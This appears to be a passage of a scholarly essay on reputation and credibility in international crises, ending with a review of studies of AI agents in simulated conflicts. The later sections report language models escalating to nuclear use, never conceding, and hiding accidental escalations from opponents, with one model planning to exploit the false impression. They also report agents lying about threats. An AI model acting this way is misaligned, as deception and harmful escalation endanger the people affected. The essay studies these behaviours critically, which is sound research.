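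Jervis, Yarhi-Milo and Casler, in *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security*, credit recent books with clarifying when observers are most likely to rely on past behavior. But they complain that scholars concentrate on reputations for resolve and neglect other kinds. Those other kinds affect whether fighting is worthwhile, because a government that fights to keep a promise may gain more than deterrence. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo point to research showing that countries that honor their alliances attract more partners and get better terms from them. A government would not gain this benefit by fighting over an issue on which it had promised nothing.

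### Small chances of an enormous war

Schelling thought that the loss of 30,000 Americans in Korea was "undoubtedly worth it" because of what it taught the Soviet Union to expect. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo thought that losses on that scale would be far too many to accept for the sake of reputation in 2016, when they were writing, and that others probably agreed. During the Cold War, the United States could be sure of repeated confrontations with the Soviet Union, but Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo saw no comparable adversary in 2016.

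Schelling's judgment depends even more on how terrible the next war might have been. Suppose a nuclear war would have killed 100 million Americans. The Korean War would then have saved more American lives than it took if it reduced the chance of a nuclear war by just over 0.03 percentage points. No statistical study could detect such a small effect, so the evidence that reputation usually matters little can't refute him.

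But the same arithmetic can count against fighting. If the Korean War had a 0.1 percent chance of becoming a nuclear war, that risk was equivalent to 100,000 American deaths, more than three times as many as the war caused. A government that justifies a limited war by the catastrophe it might prevent also has to count the chance of causing one, and it can only guess at both probabilities.

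## What lets both sides stop without losing face?

In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to a nuclear war that neither wanted. American planes had photographed Soviet missiles in Cuba, and President Kennedy had ordered a naval blockade. He later told his aide Theodore Sorensen that he had put the chance of war at between one in three and even. The United States had fifteen Jupiter missiles in Turkey, which its own officials thought obsolete, so it could have traded them for the ones in Cuba. But on October 27 the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, publicly demanded that trade. Accepting would have looked like giving up an ally's defenses under threat.

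That evening the president's brother, Robert Kennedy, told the Soviet ambassador that the Jupiters would be gone within four or five months, as long as Moscow kept the promise secret. The next day Khrushchev announced that he would withdraw his missiles in return for a public American pledge not to invade Cuba. The Jupiters left Turkey by the end of April 1963.

In the war of attrition described earlier, reducing the reputational gap from 40 to 20 would shorten the average contest from 25 days to 15 and lower its joint cost from 50 to 30. Kennedy narrowed the gap by hiding a concession. Governments can also make it unclear who conceded, attribute the concession to somebody else, or persuade the audience to view restraint more favorably.

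### Hiding the concession

The secrecy protected Kennedy better than it protected Khrushchev. The public saw the Soviet missiles leave Cuba but didn't know that Kennedy had agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. China accused Khrushchev of capitulating, and his colleagues held the crisis against him when they removed him in 1964. He could accept the secret terms partly because he could point to the American pledge not to invade Cuba as a gain from his retreat.

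Governments sometimes hide the fighting itself. From November 1950, Soviet pilots in Chinese uniforms fought American pilots over Korea, with orders to stay away from the front to avoid capture. American intelligence soon heard them speaking Russian on the radio, but the American government kept it secret. In *Secret Wars* (2018), the political scientist Austin Carson argues that the two governments were in effect cooperating to keep the war limited. If the American public had learned that Soviet pilots were killing American airmen, it might have demanded retaliation, and Truman would have looked weak if he refused.

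Washington may also have kept quiet to avoid revealing how much it could overhear. This kind of secrecy limited the war but did not end it. It even made intervention easier for Stalin, because he could send pilots without defending their presence or explaining their losses.

### Letting each side describe the result

On April 1, 2001, an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter and landed without permission on the Chinese island of Hainan. The collision killed the Chinese pilot. China held the 24 American crew members and demanded an apology. After eleven days it released them in return for a letter in which the United States said it was "very sorry" about the pilot's death and about the landing. Chinese officials presented this as the apology they had demanded. American officials said they had expressed regret but had not apologized for the flight.

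This worked because each government mostly needed to satisfy its own public, and neither had to act on the disputed words afterwards. They still had to negotiate the return of the plane, which stayed on Hainan until July. When the parties have to carry out an ambiguous agreement, they may fight about what it meant. In 1967 the UN Security Council called on Israel to withdraw "from territories occupied" in that year's war. Israel took this to mean some of the territories, and the Arab states took it to mean all of them. A clearer text would probably not have passed, but they have argued over this one for more than half a century.

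### Deferring to a third party

Dean Rusk revealed in 1987 that Kennedy had arranged in 1962 for U Thant, the UN secretary-general, to propose the missile trade if the secret offer failed. Kennedy could then have accepted a request from the United Nations instead of a demand from Khrushchev, much as a Montenegrin clan gave in to respected outsiders rather than to its enemy.

*Legitimizing Dispute Settlement* (Allee and Huth, 2006) argues that leaders go to court because a leader who would face a strong backlash at home for a voluntary concession can more easily defend one that a court has ordered. In data on nearly 1,500 rounds of talks about territory, leaders were more likely to choose a court or arbitrator when they were highly accountable to domestic opponents and when the public cared a lot about the dispute.

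They rarely made that choice, however. *Land Feuds and Their Solutions* (2006) reports that this result comes from 1,490 negotiations in 348 disputes between 1919 and 1995, and that only 30 of the negotiations, or 2 percent, led to a court or arbitrator. The finding therefore rests on few cases, and most leaders who needed political cover must have found it elsewhere or gone without.

An online experiment with 494 Indians supports the idea that court rulings make concessions politically easier. Participants read that India was giving up two of three small islands to China or Pakistan. When an international court had ordered this, the odds of a more favorable answer were about three times as high as without the order in the Chinese version, and a little over two and a half times as high in the Pakistani one. But the ruling did not reduce participants' worry that the other country would make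 further demands. A court can apparently protect a leader from voters' disapproval without easing their fear that foreign rivals will think less of the country.

Courts also have trouble getting a strong state to concede much. *Bargaining Power and the Arbitration and Adjudication of Territorial Claims* concludes that states seek and obey rulings only when they expect the outcome to reflect the balance of power. A ruling may then help a government accept terms it could have predicted, but it won't protect a weak state from terms it dislikes.

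Mediators can't impose anything, so they give leaders less political cover than legal rulings do. Beardsley and Lo (2014), in *Third-Party Conflict Management and the Willingness to Make Concessions*, argue that both can help when one side has to give up more than the other, but that mediation is substantially more limited. Leaders still seem to use mediators for cover, since in crises after the First World War, mediation was more likely when leaders had more to lose at home by seeking peace. They appeared to need this cover less when the fighting took a heavy toll, perhaps because the public could see why they wanted to stop.

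*Mediation Style and Crisis Outcomes* (Beardsley, Biswas and colleagues, 2006) compared kinds of mediation in crises from 1918 to 2001. Mediators who used their own rewards and threats did the most to bring about a formal agreement, while those who mainly helped the two sides communicate did the most to reduce tension lastingly. The second group may have had easier crises, however. In *The Mediation Dilemma*, Beardsley warns that parties may formally agree to concessions they can't sustain, and soon be at odds again. A government that conceded because a powerful mediator was involved may regret it once the mediator leaves.

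### Making restraint respectable

Sometimes a leader can change what the audience admires. In *Can China Back Down?*, Quek and Johnston (2017) asked Chinese citizens in 2015 about a hypothetical conflict with Japan and tested several ways their leaders might make a retreat more acceptable. The promising ones were threatening economic sanctions instead of force, invoking China's peaceful identity, stressing what a war would cost the economy, and accepting UN mediation.

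American military threats could instead make the public more hostile. This complicates the view that a firm threat gives an opponent a good excuse to retreat, because the same threat that makes retreat more sensible also makes it an act of submission.

Japanese leaders seem to have similar options. *To war or not to war*, an online experiment from December 2021, used a scenario in which Japan had lost control of a disputed island to China. The government could back down with less political damage by emphasizing the danger of war or the likely casualties, or by seeking UN mediation or international arbitration. UN mediation helped in both countries, which makes it attractive when each leader is waiting for the other to move first.

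Both experiments measured what a leader would lose at home, and people may react less calmly to a real crisis than to a hypothetical one. Chinese leaders' conduct is at least consistent with the idea that they can manage public opinion. *When and How China De-escalates in Crises* (Tønnesson, 2023) reviews three decades of disputes in the South China Sea and elsewhere and finds that China tends to back down when it risks a major clash, amid heavy rhetoric. That rhetoric may satisfy the public while the government backs down.

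### A mediator who sometimes stays silent

Bargaining theory gives a reason to doubt that mediators can help when parties pretend to be obstinate. In the earlier example, Anna and Boris each demand 60 percent, and each has a 5 percent chance of being obstinate. Without a mediator, a flexible party expects a payoff worth 40 percent of the whole. A mediator could privately ask each of them whether they would accept an even split, and announce it only if both say yes. Neither would have to admit to the other that they would compromise.

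But if Anna says yes and hears nothing, she knows that Boris refused. She concludes that he is obstinate, so she gives in. A flexible Boris can therefore expect 0.59 by refusing and only about 0.5 by accepting. Anna's position is the same, so both refuse and the mediator achieves nothing.

*Mediation in Reputational Bargaining* (Fanning, 2021) shows that this procedure can help flexible bargainers, but only if the mediator sometimes stays silent even when both have accepted the deal. If she does this one time in ten, Anna can't be sure that silence means Boris refused. After a silence, Anna puts the chance that he is obstinate at 34 percent, and she may hold out for another five months. Accepting is now worth 0.49 to a flexible party and refusing 0.47, so both accept. If the mediator stays silent only one time in twenty, refusing becomes the better choice again.

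The mediator also needs obstinacy to be fairly uncommon. In this example, the procedure stops working once each party has more than about a 40 percent chance of being obstinate. This fits the more general condition in Fanning's 2019 working paper, *Mediation in reputational bargaining*, that mediation helps if the chance of inflexibility is small relative to the demands. (It can also help when the parties value shares of the prize in a way that makes compromise especially attractive.)

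In *Optimal Dynamic Mediation* (2023), Fanning works out what the best mediator would do. The mediator immediately asks both parties for their private information but waits before suggesting agreements. She brings flexible parties together early and at first holds back any deal that involves an obstinate one. If she quickly told Anna to accept Boris's terms whenever he claimed to be obstinate, he would always claim to be.

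Real bargainers may not use a mediator this well. In a laboratory test of a related theory, subjects settled peacefully no more often with a mediator than without one, even when a computer mediated using the best possible procedure. Subjects were not perfectly truthful with the mediator, and although each lapse hurt the person who made it only a little, the lapses led to significantly more conflict.

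A mediator can also help when the parties fear that concessions will be used against them later. *Inefficient Concessions and Mediation* (Buzard and Horne, 2024) explores how a third party could guarantee promised concessions. Such a guarantee addresses distrust more than posturing, and the mediator needs some way to fulfill it.

### When a court or a war can settle it

*Reputational Bargaining with External Resolution Opportunities* (Ekmekci and Zhang, 2025) adds an external way to resolve the dispute, such as a court, an arbitrator or a war, to Abreu and Gul's model. Some parties have a strong case and never give in, while the others are bluffing. A party with a strong case issues an ultimatum whenever it gets the chance, and a bluffer can do the same. The opponent then either yields or lets the court decide.

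If everyone knows that a party can sue, its reputation can grow more slowly, because each month without a lawsuit is a sign that its case is weak. Suppose Anna has a 5 percent chance of having a strong case, and that a party with a strong case gets an opportunity to sue about once every ten months. Suppose also that going to court would cost Boris half the difference between their demands, and that bluffers always lose in court. Anna's reputation then grows by only about 11 percent a month while she holds out, compared with 20 percent in the earlier example.

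The effect reverses if observers expect bluffers to issue ultimatums more often than parties with strong cases do. Not suing then makes Anna look better. Ekmekci and Zhang find that the option can help a bluffer only if her initial reputation is neither very weak nor very strong. When strong cases are extremely rare, the option always hurts her, though the two sides then agree almost at once. If both sides can issue frequent ultimatums, costly disputes may persist even when strong cases are that rare.

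They suggest that the same logic applies to war, so having the option to attack may get a country fewer concessions. If its neighbors know that a truly resolved government would have attacked by now, they will take its waiting as a sign that it lacks resolve.

Deadlines also help less than they seem to. A bargainer who is pretending to be obstinate has little reason to give in while the deadline is far away. Fanning (2016), in *Reputational Bargaining and Deadlines*, uses this to explain why bargainers so often reach deals just before a deadline.

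Suppose a deadline would leave both parties with nothing, but they don't know exactly when it will come. When there is no immediate danger, Anna and Boris each concede at a rate of 0.2 a month. Once the deadline could arrive at any time, at a rate of 0.4 a month, each party's expected loss from waiting is five times as large because it now risks losing its 40 percent. The concession rate therefore rises to 1 a month. This speeds up the final stage of the bargaining, and most disputes end quickly, but about one time in six the deadline comes first and both parties get nothing.

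It matters who controls the deadline. *'Take it or Leave it' Offers* (Özyurt, 2015) models a negotiation in which one side can threaten to leave unless the other accepts. The threat produces an efficient deal but shifts bargaining power toward the side that can influence the deadline, so the other side may object to the deadline.

### What an easy exit costs

Because Kennedy kept his concession secret, Americans learned the wrong lesson from the missile crisis. For years the public story was that he had stood firm and the Soviets had backed down. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, later admitted that he and the others who knew of the concession had misled their colleagues, allies and successors into believing that standing firm had been enough.

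Lyndon Johnson, then vice president, was not at the small meeting that approved the promise about the Jupiters, and he seems not to have learned of it. That probably doesn't explain his reluctance to compromise over Vietnam, because officials who knew about the promise evidently still disagreed about credibility. Rusk and McNamara were at the meeting and still urged him to escalate in 1965, while Ball, who was also there, urged him to get out.

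Making it easy to back down can also weaken threats. Suppose a government bluffs to win something worth 10, and loses 20 if its opponent calls the bluff and it backs down. Bluffing is worthwhile only if it would work more than two-thirds of the time. If a mediator or clever wording reduces that loss to 2, bluffing is worthwhile if it would work more than one-sixth of the time. Governments will then bluff more often, so opponents will believe fewer threats, including sincere ones.

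An exit does less damage if nobody expects it when the threat is made. Khrushchev did not know about the plan involving U Thant. If he had, he could have turned down the secret offer and waited for the public trade.

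## Do AI agents escalate to protect a reputation?

When AI models played the leaders in simulated nuclear crises, they could choose among eight kinds of concession, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, but never chose any of them. Kennedy and Khrushchev, by contrast, each made concessions to end the Cuban missile crisis. Some models wrote that backing down would encourage rivals elsewhere, much as Schelling argued about Berlin. But their instructions had often included this claim, so what they wrote is weak evidence that reputation motivated them.

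### Twenty-one simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play against each other: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself. In each game, one model led a state with better technology and more nuclear weapons, and the other led a state with a much larger army.

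Each turn, a model assessed its opponent, predicted the opponent's next move, announced a move and then chose one, which could differ from its announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 moves described in words that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each model could see what its opponent had announced and done in the last five turns, and the worst deceptions stayed in its memory for longer. The players could therefore acquire reputations during a game.

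In about 650 choices, the mildest move the models made was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which they did 45 times. Payne suggests that they made no concessions because training may make it easy for models to learn escalation but not capitulation, or because they may treat any concession as disastrous for their reputation.

The scoring may explain the escalation more simply. Each turn, the side that made the more aggressive move gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two moves, and a side that got far enough ahead won outright. The models didn't see how the moves ranked numerically, but they could see how the territory changed. A model that conceded while its opponent pressed on would lose territory. The rules also gave the players no way to settle, so they could not reach the kind of bargain that Fearon argues both sides should prefer to war.

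Threats seldom made opponents back off. Payne counted 268 moves at the nuclear level, the mildest of which was announcing that nuclear weapons were "under consideration," and found that opponents de-escalated after 25 percent of them. For moves at or above limited nuclear use, he gives 18 percent in one place and 14 percent in another. These figures don't show that a tough reputation fails to deter, because the game put both sides in a crisis from the first turn and so left out challengers who would stay away from a government that looks resolute. The 25 percent is also hard to interpret without knowing how often opponents de-escalated after milder moves.

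### Where the talk of credibility came from

In one game against a copy of itself, Claude chose to launch several nuclear strikes. It reasoned that if it backed down, "every rival worldwide will see that sustained pressure can defeat my resolve."

The prompt for that scenario had included a warning to the declining power that appearing weak would "embolden other challengers worldwide." In another scenario's prompt, three allies were watching the dispute as a direct test of the player's resolve. Four of the seven scenarios contained some warning that giving way would weaken alliances or invite further challenges. The other three were about scarce minerals, an expected nuclear attack and the survival of the government.

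The descriptions of the two leaders encouraged the same reasoning. President Alpha was "image-conscious," and credibility was first on his list of concerns. Premier Beta had staked his reputation on challenging the international order. Each model also had to rate its opponent's credibility every turn. A model that was only playing its part well would talk about credibility, whether or not it would try to protect its reputation in other settings.

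Payne answers this objection by noting that the models behaved very differently when given the same descriptions. GPT-5.2 played against a copy of itself in the scenario with the watching allies. The game lasted 40 turns, and neither side went beyond announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration, even though one was slowly losing territory. When Claude played against Gemini in the same scenario, the game escalated to threats against major cities and ended after 16 turns. So the warnings alone didn't make every model escalate. But this doesn't show that the models would have thought about their reputations without the warnings.

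The warnings don't seem to have been the main cause of escalation. They appeared in every scenario without a deadline but in only one of the four with a deadline. Yet Claude and Gemini were about equally aggressive on average in both groups, and GPT-5.2 was far more aggressive when there was a deadline. Against the other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline and won six of its eight games with one.

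GPT-5.2's reasoning near a deadline was mostly about losing. On the last turn of the dispute over minerals, it wrote that "there is no future turn to recover," used a nuclear weapon and won. A reputation within the game should matter less as the last turn approaches, as it does in Selten's chain-store game, so GPT-5.2's late escalation looks more like an attempt to win than to build a reputation. The comparison between scenarios with and without deadlines is rough, because they also differed in other ways.

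Payne cites a study by Max Lamparth and colleagues that gives another reason to be careful about the prompts. In a simulated crisis between the United States and China, they found that language models were more aggressive than human experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was described.

### How the models used their reputations

The models treated reputation as something they could exploit. Claude's low-level moves matched its announcements 84 percent of the time, but its more serious moves usually went further than it had announced. Its opponents could see this pattern in their records but failed to adapt to it.

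GPT-5.2 had the best reputation for following through on its stated aims, but in games without a deadline this did not give it a reputation for resolve. Its stated aims in those games were modest, and because it kept to them, opponents learned that it was seldom dangerous and escalated.

The clearest sign of concern for reputation comes from accidents. In 18 of the 21 games, the simulation replaced a nuclear-level move with a more extreme one, and only the side that had made the move knew it was an accident. The prompts invited the models to consider telling their opponents, but none told them. Gemini, playing a copy of itself, wrote that its accident had probably made it look more willing to take risks than it was, and that it would take advantage of this. A model that mainly wanted to avoid a nuclear war would have had good reason to explain. The opponents attributed the accidents to the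 character of the model whose move had been changed, as Mercer would expect.

Even this evidence depends partly on what the models wrote, and their stated reasons may not have produced their choices. Payne had them write their assessments before choosing a move, which makes it harder to invent a justification afterwards but doesn't rule it out.

He also concludes that high credibility on both sides can speed up a conflict. Claude's game against itself fits this, since it ended in seven turns. But GPT-5.2's game against itself also had high credibility on both sides, and it was one of the two longest in the tournament. Each model played itself only once, so these games can't settle the question.

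Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few to be confident about all his findings. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

### Attacks with no reputation at stake

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, used a much simpler game with no leaders, allies or talk of credibility. In each period, two models chose at the same time to attack or do nothing. The best outcome for a model was attacking while the other did nothing, followed by both doing nothing, both attacking, and doing nothing while the other attacked. Any attack ended the game. Otherwise it continued for up to ten periods, though the models were told only that the number of periods was unknown.

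Four models each played this version 20 times, and 65 percent of the games ended in an attack. Reputation can't explain these attacks, because an attack ended the game and left no later opponent to impress, and 51 of the 52 attacks came in the first period, when neither side had a record. Many of the attacking models reasoned that striking first would protect them from the worst outcome. Language models can therefore attack early even when they have no reputation to protect, so reputation isn't needed to explain the escalation in Payne's games either.

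When the models could also send each other public messages, only 42.5 percent of games ended in an attack. One GPT-5 player proposed that anyone who wanted to end the peace should announce it a round in advance. First-period attacks fell from 51 to 33, even though no player had read a message yet. The prospect of communicating apparently made some models wait, or perhaps its mention in the prompt suggested cooperation.

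In another version, Chupilkin told the models that there would be exactly ten periods. Every game then ended in an attack, usually in the first period. The known ending removed the main reason to be peaceful, which was to keep the peace going. It has the opposite effect in the chain store game, where it removes the reason to fight. The prospect of future rounds can therefore make agents more peaceful or more aggressive, depending on what they hope to gain from a reputation.

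The two studies also differ on which models are aggressive. Claude Sonnet 4 was the most successful escalator in Payne's games, but Anthropic's Sonnet never attacked in Chupilkin's basic game. GPT-5 attacked in nearly all of Chupilkin's games, while GPT-5.2 was the most restrained player in Payne's games without a deadline. The model versions may differ, but it seems risky to call any of these models aggressive based on one game.

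### A reputation for telling the truth

*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci et al., 2026) compared games with and without a record of past behavior. Twenty copies of GPT-5 Mini built up industry and armies, attacked their neighbors to take their industry, and consumed a shared natural resource. If it ran out, everyone lost. Agents could announce whom they would attack next. In the games with a record, they could also see how often each neighbor's announcements had matched its actions.

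Adding the record of past honesty reduced the share of games in which everyone lost from 13 percent to zero, and more of the natural resource remained at the end. But it hardly affected the fighting, changing the average number of attacks by fewer than ten per game, out of more than 300. Attacks rose mainly when the instructions gave agents permission to lie. Bhandary and colleagues' statement that the features they tested were often accompanied by more conflict is therefore misleading about the record.

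The record measured only honesty, so it makes sense that it didn't stop attacks. An agent that announced an attack and carried it out kept a perfect record, but one that made a threat and then dropped it counted as having lied. If agents cared enough about such a record, it could encourage them to carry out threats they would rather drop, as audience costs do for leaders. Bhandary and colleagues found no sign of this, since agents lied about as often with the record as without it. The most common lies were empty threats and attacks on a different target from the one announced.

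### How training could reward toughness

The language models in these studies were following prompts. In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earned more reward. An agent trained this way could acquire a tough reputation even if nobody mentioned credibility to it.

Suppose such an agent sometimes refuses to give way. It does worse at first, because the resulting fights hurt both sides. But if its opponents are also learning, they learn that they gain little by challenging it and begin to leave it alone. Refusing now brings the agent more reward than conceding did, so it refuses more often. If opponents also respond to each concession by demanding more, it learns to avoid conceding. The agent ends up behaving like Kreps and Wilson's flexible defender, even though it has no concept of reputation.

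For an AI agent to learn to escalate to protect its reputation, opponents have to recognize it and adjust to it, and training has to credit it for rewards that arrive long after the fight. An agent that learned only from the immediate result would avoid fights in which it lost more than it gained.

Suppose Anna and Boris play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Anna always defects in the round after Boris defects, and she cooperates five times in seven after he cooperates.

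Each time Boris cooperates, he loses 1 in that round but raises the chance that Anna will cooperate in the next round from zero to 5/7, which is worth 2 × 5/7, or about 1.43, to him. If he learns to maximize his long-run reward, he will always cooperate. He then averages 1.43 a round and Anna averages 2.29, more than the 2 she would get if both always cooperated.

Game theorists call this extortion. In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022), Christopher Lu and colleagues reported that an agent trained to influence other learners discovered an extortion strategy in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. But when two such agents trained against each other, they ended up cooperating, whereas two players who both stuck to Anna's strategy would soon stop cooperating altogether and get 1 each.

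Fighting for reputation requires more than extortion. Anna's toughness influences Boris because he experiences it himself. It could deter other opponents only if they could see it before they met her.

### A reputation for cooperating

A reputation can also make learning agents more cooperative. *Gossip Agents* (Wu, 2026) had 15 agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs, in random groups of five that changed every round. Observers thought better of an agent that cooperated and worse of one that defected against them when they had cooperated. In some versions, they also shared these opinions. Agents without reputations learned to defect, while those with reputations cooperated in about 95 percent of rounds.

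This result was likely because Wu added each agent's reputation, a number between −1 and 1, directly to its reward. In a group of cooperators, an agent with a perfect reputation got 3 a round by cooperating (2 from the game plus 1 for reputation), while one that always defected got 2 (3 from the game minus 1 for reputation). The experiment shows that agents can learn to earn a good reputation when they are rewarded for having one. It provides less evidence about whether they would cooperate just because others treat cooperators better.

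Wu's second game was closer to a conflict. Ten agents gathered apples that grew back only if some were left, and they could use a beam to remove one another from play temporarily. In earlier experiments by Julien Pérolat and colleagues, which Wu describes, agents had no reputations to defend, but they still learned, without being told to, to use the beam on competitors for the apples.

In Wu's version, agents lost reputation if they took one of the last apples in sight or used the beam on an agent in good standing. The agents became more peaceful and collected more than twice as many apples as agents without reputations. But they could attack an agent with a bad reputation without damaging their own. When every agent shared its opinions with all the others, more of the attacks hit agents with bad reputations, and the apples were less equally distributed.

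### The same act on different records

Whether a reputation encourages fighting depends largely on which behavior observers record. The table shows how the same act would affect three kinds of record.

| What an agent does | Record of honesty | Record of cooperation | Record of toughness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threatens to attack and does | Improves | Worsens | Improves |
| Threatens to attack and backs down | Worsens | Improves | Worsens |
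| Promises peace and keeps the promise under pressure | Improves | Improves | Worsens |
| Promises peace and attacks | Worsens | Worsens | Improves |

Wu's agents had a record of how cooperative they had been, and Bhandary and colleagues' agents had a record of how honest they had been. Payne's models could see every announcement and move, so they could judge both honesty and toughness. None of these experiments gave agents a record only of whether they had given way, which would be closest to the record Schelling thought the Soviets were keeping.

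Whether agents escalate also depends on which behavior improves their reputation. If Wu had instead improved an agent's reputation each time it attacked another agent that took its apples, agents trained with the same method might have behaved somewhat like the Sarakatsan shepherds. A designer who adds a reputation system to make AI agents trustworthy should therefore check whether agents can also improve their reputation by refusing reasonable compromises.

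### The test that would separate the motives

To find out whether agents fight for reputation, researchers would need to run the same dispute with and without observers, and with and without later disputes. Suppose a challenger demands something worth 10 points to an agent, and the agent would lose 20 points by fighting to keep it. Researchers would vary whether other agents see what happens and whether the agent then faces ten new challengers or none. The later challengers should be new because, as Chupilkin's games show, removing future rounds with the same opponent also removes a reason to be peaceful.

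If reputation is the motive, the agent should fight more when it has both observers and later challengers. Suppose it fights in these percentages of games:

| | No later challengers | Later challengers |
|---|---|---|
| No observers | 10% | 12% |
| Observers | 15% | 45% |

Later challengers raise the rate by 30 percentage points when others are watching but by only 2 when nobody is. The 28-point difference would be the effect of reputation. The 10 percent rate of fighting in the first cell would need another explanation, such as a habit the model learned from human writing.

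The prompts should describe the rules without mentioning credibility, strength or what rivals will conclude. Conceding should also be a sensible choice in some versions of the game, which it hardly ever was in Payne's games. Because Payne and Chupilkin got such different results from related models, researchers would need to test many models and several wordings.

Researchers should also record what the later challengers do. If agents fight to impress observers who then challenge them just as often, the fighting has no deterrent effect.

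## Would AI agents without pride or honor still fight for reputation?

A computer program that feels nothing can still have a reason to fight over something worthless. In the models described earlier, a flexible chain store starts a price war only because doing so may scare off later competitors, and a program could make the same calculation. But people also fight because giving way is humiliating, because they would lose their jobs if defeated, or because they have already lost so much. If AI agents lack these motives, they may fight less than people do.

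### What the strategic motive needs

A party has a strategic reason to fight for its reputation if it expects further disputes, its future opponents can learn how it behaved in this one, they are unsure how much it will bear before giving way, and it will do better if they think it is tough.

None of these conditions requires a feeling. Suppose a retailer uses a program to negotiate with hundreds of suppliers, who tell each other how their negotiations went. Some retailers forbid their programs to pay more than a fixed price, and suppliers can't tell which ones. A program without that restriction can gain by refusing reasonable offers, because suppliers may think it is forbidden to accept them. The bargaining models assume that some bargainers are obstinate, so that others can imitate them. A strong sense of honor might make a person obstinate, and a strict instruction is enough to make a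 program behave the same way.

Work on conflict between AI systems also emphasizes causes that don't depend on emotion. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) sets out a plan for research on preventing such conflict, starting from Fearon's two main explanations for war, private information and promises that nobody can enforce. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) likewise lists information asymmetries, commitment and trust among its risk factors.

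An agent without honor should still behave differently from a person when nothing later depends on the dispute. Clifton illustrates this with a one-off threat. Once the target has refused to give in, carrying out the threat only leaves the threatener worse off, so a target that expects a sensible opponent will refuse. People often don't behave this way. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and the other can accept the split or leave both of them with nothing. People typically reject unfair splits, even though this costs them money.

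Clifton suggests that AI agents could acquire the same habit by training alongside other agents, or that humans who help make their decisions could bring the habit with them.

Lacking emotions could even make some fights more likely. Clifton points out that AIs have no evolved way of showing credible anger. A visibly furious man may not need to hit anyone to convince others he will fight. An agent that can't convince others this way may have to rely on its record, and it can only build a record of toughness by fighting.

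### How much would be missing?

Nobody can say exactly how much of human conflict is strategic and how much is emotional, but the evidence from earlier sections suggests that some of the motives these AI agents would lack matter more than others.

Honor and shame probably matter a lot. High self-monitors seem to enjoy looking resolute, apart from any practical benefit, and insulted Southerners in the Michigan experiments had no later dispute with the man who bumped into them. If shame accounted for half of the reputational gap of 40 in the war of attrition, removing it would shorten the average contest from 25 days to 15, still three times the 5 days it lasts when the parties care only about the prize.

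Fear of losing office can also lead leaders to prolong a war, as Nixon's attention to the 1972 election suggests. An AI agent can behave the same way without feeling fear. If a developer awards it 1 point for winning and 0 for any kind of loss, it has the same reason to gamble on a losing war. It will continue for a 10 percent chance of winning, however much damage that does to everyone else.

Attachment to past losses is probably the weakest of these motives. Attempts to repeat Staw's experiment have had mixed results, and Nixon stayed for a long time in a war he had not started.

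### Do language models cling to past losses?

Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, gave Staw's task to OpenAI's o4-mini. When the model had chosen a division that then did badly, it gave that division only $4.7 million of the next $20 million. When somebody else had chosen the division, it gave $5.2 million. Unlike Staw's students, the model gave slightly less after its own mistakes than after somebody else's, even though the researchers had told it in the prompt that its job depended on good judgment.

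The model showed just as little sentiment when it acted as an adviser. In 500 trials, an executive proposed putting more money into a failing division, and the model never supported the plan.

Pairs of models apparently did much worse. Barkett and colleagues had two models exchange three rounds of messages about a failing investment. When the prompt described the models as equals, 99.2 percent of pairs escalated, compared with 46.2 percent when one model decided and the other only advised. If this is right, two agents could talk each other into continuing a losing fight that either would have abandoned alone.

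The 99.2 percent figure may be wrong, however. Barkett and colleagues say that if hierarchy made no difference, each group would be expected to have about 68 escalations, but the rates they report imply about 182. Sixty-eight is the expected number of pairs that did not escalate, so they may have confused the two outcomes somewhere. In their discussion, they also describe the decisions in this experiment as rational. If the reported rates are reversed, nearly all the equal pairs abandoned the failing division.

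Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, found no sunk-cost effect in gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Bose asked the model whether to continue various projects, and mentioned an earlier investment in only some of the prompts. In people, mentioning the investment raises the share who continue by about 35 percentage points. In the model, it changed the share by less than 2 points in each of twelve versions of the test, including those that named the sunk-cost experiment. But the test was easy, because the prompts also said that continuing had poor prospects and that stopping was more cost-effective, and a government deciding whether to fight on rarely has such clear information.

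The models did less well when they had to work out for themselves when to stop. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) used a game in which players fill a net with one kind of sea animal. Switching to another kind empties the net but is often worthwhile, because the number of animals on offer keeps changing. A score of 0 means the best balance between staying and switching, and higher scores mean staying too long. People scored 3.17, GPT-5 4.55 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 2.49. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched only once in each of 10 games and never in the other 30.

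These models can't have been protecting a reputation, since the game had no opponents or observers. The lost progress may not have influenced them either. In the same researchers' main experiment, where switching goals carried no penalty, most models still kept choosing the same goal.

Xiao and Yu's *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) comes closer to identifying the cause. They gave models a question to research and a record of ten searches that had led nowhere. Other instances of the same models received an equally long record of searches on unrelated documents. In eight of the nine models, the dead-end record made the agent less likely to try a more productive approach. The difference was 5 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol, 15 for Claude Opus 5 and 63.5 for Qwen3-Next.

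Telling the agent that the work was its own, rather than a previous assistant's, made no detectable difference. This counts against self-justification, which should affect only the agent that made the mistake. (In this comparison the earlier work appeared as brief notes, which may have made it feel less like the agent's own in either case.)

So some language models do persist too long, but probably for a different reason than people do. A long record of doing one thing seems to make them more likely to keep doing it. This could prolong a conflict without any pride or concern for reputation. It also suggests that replacing an agent during a dispute may help less than replacing a president, if the new agent reads the old one's record.

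### What role-play prompts can show

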